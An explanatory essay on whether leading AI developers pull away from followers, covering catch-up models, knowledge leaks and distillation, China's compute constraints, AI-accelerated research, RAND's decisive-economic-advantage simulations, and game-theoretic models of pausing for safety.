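A developer can use the newest method in its next model without having used the older ones, so it can catch up in one jump. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier.

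But a follower that knows a method still has to train a model that uses it. A training run might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. The follower also has to find out which details matter. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Copying has therefore not spared them from doing their own research.

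A follower can also catch up in one skill and remain behind in another. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in Arena's website coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was far behind at exploiting software vulnerabilities, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated it from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

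Of the earlier models, the one by López-Salido and colleagues comes closest to fitting AI developers. In it, a success usually closes one step of the gap and occasionally closes all of it. But it still treats technology as a single ladder, whereas AI developers climb several at once.

### Catching up on a leaderboard

Raman and colleagues model this competition across several skills. Each developer divides its investment among categories such as coding and mathematics, and its payoff is

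average over rivals of [Σ *w*(*k*) σ(own capability in *k* − rival's capability in *k*)] − cost of investment,

where *w*(*k*) is the weight of category *k* and σ converts a difference in capability into a chance of winning a vote. Raman and colleagues show that performance converges if returns to investment keep diminishing and every developer closes at least a fixed fraction of its gap in each period.

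Both conditions favour the laggard. Developers in the model also consider only the current period's payoff, so a leader never invests now to discourage rivals later. Returns have not clearly diminished. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

To look for catch-up in practice, Raman and colleagues used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. They examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, and compared eight categories each time:

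improvement = β × gap to the best rival before the release + developer's average in the category + category's average in the quarter + error

Raman and colleagues estimated β at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117. If a developer was 10 points further behind than usual in a category, its next model improved by an extra 4.8 points there. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Random noise in the votes can produce a false pattern of this kind, but the estimate barely changed when they corrected for it.

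The result does not mean laggards are catching up overall. Suppose a developer is 60 points behind in coding and 40 behind in writing, and the leader improves by 50 points in both. If the laggard improves by 54.8 points in coding and 45.2 in writing, its progress fits the estimate exactly. Its gaps are now 55.2 and 44.8 points, but it is still 50 points behind on average.

The pattern could also arise without any response to rivals. If one model happens to be unusually weak at coding, the next is likely to be closer to the developer's normal standard. Correcting for noise in the votes doesn't remove this effect, because the first model really was weaker. This explanation fits Raman and colleagues' finding that developers improved most where they had been weak themselves, rather than where a rival was unusually strong.

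Their separate evidence for overall convergence is that the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th-ranked model fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. But these rankings are based on votes, which do not always reflect differences that matter in harder work. Voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI. That corresponds to a gap of about 42 rating points. On Epoch AI's own index, open-weight models fell slightly further behind between October 2025 and May 2026.

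Arena ratings also exclude unreleased models and are a poor guide to revenue. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, a measure of how widely usage is spread, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But usage is a poor guide to revenue too, since a developer that handles twice as much text as a rival at a tenth of the price earns only a fifth as much.

### Can laggards pay for the chase?

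High running costs can make a laggard quit, and AI developers' costs are very high. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that research costs were the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable.

So far investors have been willing to pay. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, as CAISI reports. Such a price depends on confidence in the company's future, so investors could quickly stop funding it if it kept falling further behind.

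The leaders rely on outside finance too. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected that investment by five large American technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. It also judged that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on Anthropic's growth.

For Chinese developers, chips may be a tighter limit than money. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. It also found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that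 continues, Horinger will have about 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

A comparison of two sites is a rough guide to a whole country's resources, and China is developing larger sites. Z.ai has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre built with Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. If the full gigawatt went to chips as efficient as Horinger's, the finished site would have about 40% of Colossus 2's present capacity. DeepSeek plans a site of similar size that could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

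The supply of Chinese chips may still grow too slowly to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's advantage in total computing power will only halve, from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Chinese developers can partly avoid this limit by renting foreign computers or smuggling chips.

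### How knowledge leaks

A follower with less compute can reduce how much it needs by learning from the leader. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and published information helps rivals reconstruct a method. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. DeepSeek has also trained smaller models on the answers of its own R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97% for R1. On a harder science benchmark, it scored 62%, compared with 72% for R1 and 34% for the smallest of these models.

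Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Other kinds of copying help followers less, because leaders also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models. AI developers therefore don't fit the assumption that a laggard can copy without effort, since imitation saves followers some research but still leaves them a lot to do.

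### How long would a follower need to catch up?

Lags look backwards, whereas a follower wants to know how long it would take to reach today's frontier. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that these are different questions and that the second requires a forecast. Gan offers a simple formula for it. The follower's speed is

*a* + δ × gap,

where *a* is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the gap that leaked knowledge closes per month. The gap here is a continuous measure of capability instead of a number of steps. Leaks help most when the follower is far behind, because it then has more to learn.

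Suppose the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀. The gap *G* then changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*), so *G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) = 0. If *u* = δ*G*₀/*a* is the ratio of leaked to own progress at the moment the leader stops, this happens after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ.

The raw lead *L* is how long the follower would need at its initial speed. If it was keeping pace with the leader until then, this is also its lag:

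*L* = *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) = *u*/[δ(1 + *u*)].

Dividing *T* by *L* removes δ and leaves

*T*/*L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

Without leaks the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises with *u*, because a follower that depends on leaks slows down as it runs out of things to learn. A ratio of 2 implies *u* ≈ 3.9, since (4.9 × ln 4.9)/3.9 ≈ 2. The table applies the formula to a catch-up time of 12 months.

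| Raw lead | Ratio *T*/*L* | *u* | Share of follower's initial progress from leaks | Catch-up time from own research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% | 30 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |

With a six-month lead, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's fuller calibration lets research speed up as compute grows and AI improves. It keeps the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and its results are similar. Leaks close 10.6% of the gap per month and provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. On average, this closes the gap as fast as if the follower copied the leader in one jump about 1.3 times a year. But leaks alone would never close the gap completely, whereas a single successful copy would.

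These percentages follow from the lag and the catch-up time, which Gan took from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not measurements of how much knowledge leaks. Measured lags can't show this either, because a follower that stays six months behind could be doing all its own research or almost none. To tell which, we would have to see what happens to the follower when the leader stops advancing or the leaks stop.

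Compute provides a partial check on Gan's calibration, in which the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, which implies that the leader has about 58 times as much research compute as the follower. If the leader had only ten times as much, the follower's own research would run at 32% of the leader's speed. That speed falls between those in two other cases that Gan works out, in which the follower catches up in 9.1 and 7.6 months, so the 12-month figure may be too long for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. With equal compute and no leaks, a follower six months behind would catch up in only 4.4 months, because it could cover the same ground with more compute than the leader had at the time.

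If the leader moves at a constant speed *v* greater than *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, so the follower neither catches up nor keeps falling further behind. This resembles the perpetual catch-up that Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, sees between open and closed models.

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months is steady. In the constant-speed case with a six-month lead, if the leader doubles its speed while the follower's own research and the rate of leaks stay the same, the gap eventually grows to 2.3 times its original size. The lag rises only from 6 months to 6.8, because the leader now covers that distance twice as fast.

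## What changes when AI speeds up its developer's own research?

In most of the models so far, better technology raises a firm's profits but doesn't speed up its research. For an AI developer it can do both, because the developer can use its own AI systems to help build the next ones.

Suppose each step multiplies a firm's research speed by 1.1. A leader three steps ahead then makes 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33 times as much progress as the laggard from the same effort. The table shows the laggard's prospects if both firms always exert the same effort and each success moves a firm forward one step.

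| Gap | Leader's speed relative to the laggard's | Chance that the laggard ever draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.10 | 76% |
| 3 steps | 1.33 | 35% |
| 5 steps | 1.61 | 12% |
| 10 steps | 2.59 | 0.2% |

Without this feedback, the laggard would be certain to draw level eventually, though it might have to wait a very long time.

If the laggard could catch up in a single jump, that would undo much of the effect. A leader ten steps ahead would gain an average of 2.59 steps for each success by the laggard, but that success would erase the whole lead. Any lead of 2 to 38 steps would tend to shrink.

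Feedback can also change how hard the firms work. In the one-step race discussed earlier, a leader whose knowledge doubled the productivity of its effort worked harder than the laggard, even though it had less to gain from winning.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

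| What the developer reported | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026: staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive | People may overrate their own gains |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026: each engineer added about 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024 | More code does not always mean more progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026: its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models | Research involves more than separate decisions |
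| OpenAI, July 2026: the share of research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months | It shows how much staff use AI, but not what they gain from it |

The figures were rising steeply, so those for late 2026 are probably higher. Estimates from outside these companies were lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. In developers' tests of research skills, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

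Even if staff get four times as much done, research speeds up by less than four times because it also needs computing power for experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, total research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, under a standard economic approximation.

### Could progress keep speeding up by itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Better AI makes research more productive, but further improvements become harder to find, and either effect could be larger.

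By one rough estimate, a 15% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by one point. After each such improvement, research effort has to grow by about 15% to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if each extra point makes research more than 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If that 16-point improvement raised their productivity fourfold, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. That estimate is below the threshold, even though it is probably too high. Using the factor of 1.6 for total research effort instead gives about 3% per point.

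But these are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### What acceleration does to a lead

Their model has no rival developers, so it can't show whether a leader would pull away. Suppose instead that two developers have equal resources, learn nothing from each other and start six months apart. Each begins at a speed of 6 steps a year, and every step it completes multiplies its speed by 1.1.

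The leader is 3.5 steps ahead when the follower starts and 11.6 steps ahead a year later. The follower is still exactly six months behind, because it goes through the same stages at the same speeds, only later. But because progress has accelerated, those six months now contain more than three times as many steps. This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in capability.

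About three months later in the example, the leader's speed would become infinite, so something would have to slow it down before then. The limit might come from a part of the work that AI can't improve. Suppose training a model involves two tasks that need equal amounts of computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. However much that task improves, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. As the leader approached this limit, it would slow down, and a six-month lag would again equal fewer steps.

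AI may also speed up only research whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A leader could then move far ahead in some kinds of AI research while its products remained only slightly better than its rivals'.

### When laboratories learn from one another

If developers learn from one another, progress can speed up while the gap between them shrinks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. This number is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. An improvement's effect grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

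An improvement at one laboratory can also help others. Suppose the first of two laboratories makes an advance worth 10 units. If both are closed, the advance leads to 11 units at the first laboratory in the next cycle and none at the second. If both are open, it leads to 7 at the first and 4 at the second.

| | Start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: total effect | 10 | 11 | 12.1 |
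| Closed: gap between the laboratories | 10 | 11 | 12.1 |
| Open: total effect | 10 | 11 | 12.1 |
| Open: gap between the laboratories | 10 | 3 | 0.9 |

The total grows equally fast in both cases, but the gap grows only if the laboratories are closed. Neither open laboratory could sustain the growth alone, because its own reproduction number is 0.7.

Burtsev finds similar patterns in simulations with three laboratories. When the laboratories are closed and the leader has the strongest internal feedback, their capabilities gradually diverge. When they are open, progress can become self-sustaining even though no single laboratory's reproduction number reaches 1. The open group takes 2.8 years to go from the model's threshold for general AI to its threshold for superintelligence, while the closed group takes 6.1 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate these mechanisms, so the timings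 are not forecasts.

The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a lead can grow. If each cycle multiplies a closed laboratory's advantage by 1.2, two cycles a year multiply it by 1.44 and four cycles by 2.07. Spending more on research can raise this limit only if it shortens the cycle.

### When a lead pays for more hardware

A lead in AI may also grow because it brings in money that the leader can spend on extending it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models this for two rival economies instead of two firms. The paper defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up through its own efforts.

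The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*T*), in how widely it uses AI (*D*, for deployment) and in hardware (*H*). Together with ordinary capital, these determine the income gap *Y*. Each gap here is the logarithm of a ratio instead of a number of steps, so a technology gap of 0.7 means that the leader's technology is about twice as good. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

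d*T*/d*t* = *aT* + *p* min(*D*, *H*)

d*D*/d*t* = *bD* + *qT* − *k* max(*D* − *H*, 0)

d*H*/d*t* = *cH* + *mY*

The most important parameter is *a*, which measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if the follower's learning outweighs the leader's research feedback, and positive if the feedback is stronger. The parameters *b* and *c* are always negative, because advantages in deployment and hardware tend to fade. Using AI widely helps improve it (*p*), better AI has more uses (*q*), and extra income pays for more hardware (*m*). The term with *k* limits deployment when hardware is too scarce.

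There are four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and whether investment in ordinary capital responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

If *a* is positive, the lead is self-reinforcing in all four cases. If *a* is negative, the lead can still grow. When hardware is plentiful, it grows if *pq* > *ab*, that is, if the feedback between technology and deployment is stronger than the forces closing the two gaps. For example, if *a* and *b* are both −0.2, the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year when *p* and *q* are both 0.3, but shrink when they are both 0.1.

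When hardware is scarce, the leader has to spend its extra income on hardware before it can use more AI. With fast investment, the gaps grow if *pm* > *a*(*c* + *m*). Suppose *a* is −0.1, *c* is −0.15 and *p* is 0.5. The gaps eventually grow by about 15% a year if *m* is 0.1, but they shrink if *m* is 0.003. These are the highest and lowest values of *m* that Sytsma considers, corresponding to spending 10% and 0.3% of national income on AI infrastructure. Scarce hardware therefore doesn't always help the follower, since the richer leader can afford to buy more of it.

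### What the RAND simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with most parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In 21% of the runs, the gap between leader and follower was bound to shrink. In another 28% it tended to grow, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher than the follower's on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

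A longer head start hardly affected whether the gaps tended to grow, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the leader became 100 times as rich in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one.

The technology gap was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap. Nearly all the other runs that reached it depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two depended on deployment and technology alone.

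These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the other runs, somewhat under half had growing gaps, and only about 5% reached a 100-fold income gap. A range centred on zero would have produced far fewer extreme outcomes.

The upper limit of 0.5 assumes that only the leader automates its AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after copying. The first assumption is doubtful for rivals that are a few months apart and already use AI in their research. The lower limit may also understate copying. At −0.3 a year, a follower would need more than two years to close half the technology gap. In Gan's calibration for AI developers, leaks alone close the gap about four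 times as fast.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could have prevented the 100-fold gaps by acting once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective of two policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of hardware. The table shows how often this policy kept the income gap below 100-fold.

| Strength of restrictions | Technology gap feeds on itself | Other runs |
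|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, strong restrictions that began earlier succeeded about 25% of the time. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. That fits these runs, but in the other runs strength made a large difference even when the follower acted late. The medium policy also lowered *a* by only 0.04, which left *a* positive in most of the self-reinforcing runs, so the low success rates there largely reflect how mild the restrictions were.

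The model makes other strong assumptions, including that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a shortage of people never limits output. Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption changes how quickly the income gap grows but does not necessarily stop it from growing. The model also assumes that AI systems remain under human control and that the forces closing a gap do not become proportionally stronger as it widens. If they did, the gaps might stop growing at some very large size.

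The most important omission for the question of whether leaders pull ahead is that neither economy chooses how much research to do. The leader can't relax, and the follower can't give up or try harder. This leaves out the incentives that are central to patent-race and step-by-step models.

### Can a follower build on the leader's model?

Using AI to speed up research helps the leader less if its rivals can use the same AI. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to help build a seventh, and the seventh to help build an eighth. If it then sells access to the eighth, a follower could use that model to help build a ninth without having paid to develop the seventh or eighth.

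If a follower can use the leader's released models, the leader's advantage in research speed depends on how far its best internal model is ahead of its best released one. Suppose each step multiplies research speed by 1.1 and the released model is one step behind the internal one. The leader is then only 1.1 times as fast as a follower three steps behind, instead of 1.33 times. The follower would still need enough computing power to run the model and carry out experiments.

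The leader could respond by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling a weaker one, or one that is good only at certain tasks. It could also limit how much each customer can use a model, since automating research might require running a great many copies at once. Forbidding customers to build competing models would be simpler but might be hard to enforce. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model.

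Holding back an AI model also costs the leader revenue that could have paid for more computing power. As with the shelved innovations in the model of Aghion and colleagues, a leader loses least by waiting when it is already far ahead.

### Unreleased models and shared danger

Internal models also let a developer get ahead before its rivals can react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn about a rival's model only when it comes into use, so a longer delay before release allows a larger lead.

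That model assumes that better AI doesn't speed up research. If it does, secrecy is more valuable. In the earlier example, a developer secretly worked at full speed for six months while its rival worked at half speed, and gained a lasting lead of three months' progress. If full speed is 6 steps a year, that lead is 1.5 steps. If each step also makes research 10% faster, the lead is 1.9 steps when the rival finds out and speeds up too, and 7.3 steps a year later.

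*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also suggests why a leader might let its rival catch up. In the model, a disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A follower adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which a leader that has not gone too far pauses while the follower works at full speed. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research allows.

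If the risk is too low, the firms can't sustain this restraint. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay makes secret progress more profitable. Outside evaluators based at the companies could help by revealing progress before a model is released.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study when firms stop development for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past the point where further progress would be too risky even if its rival had stopped. If they find out only after a delay, they may go further, and if they also have little trust in each other's rationality, both continue until disaster strikes. But the firms are identical and advance at the same speed, so one can get ahead only by stopping later. The model can show how far the technology will go, but not whether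 a leader with faster research would pull away.
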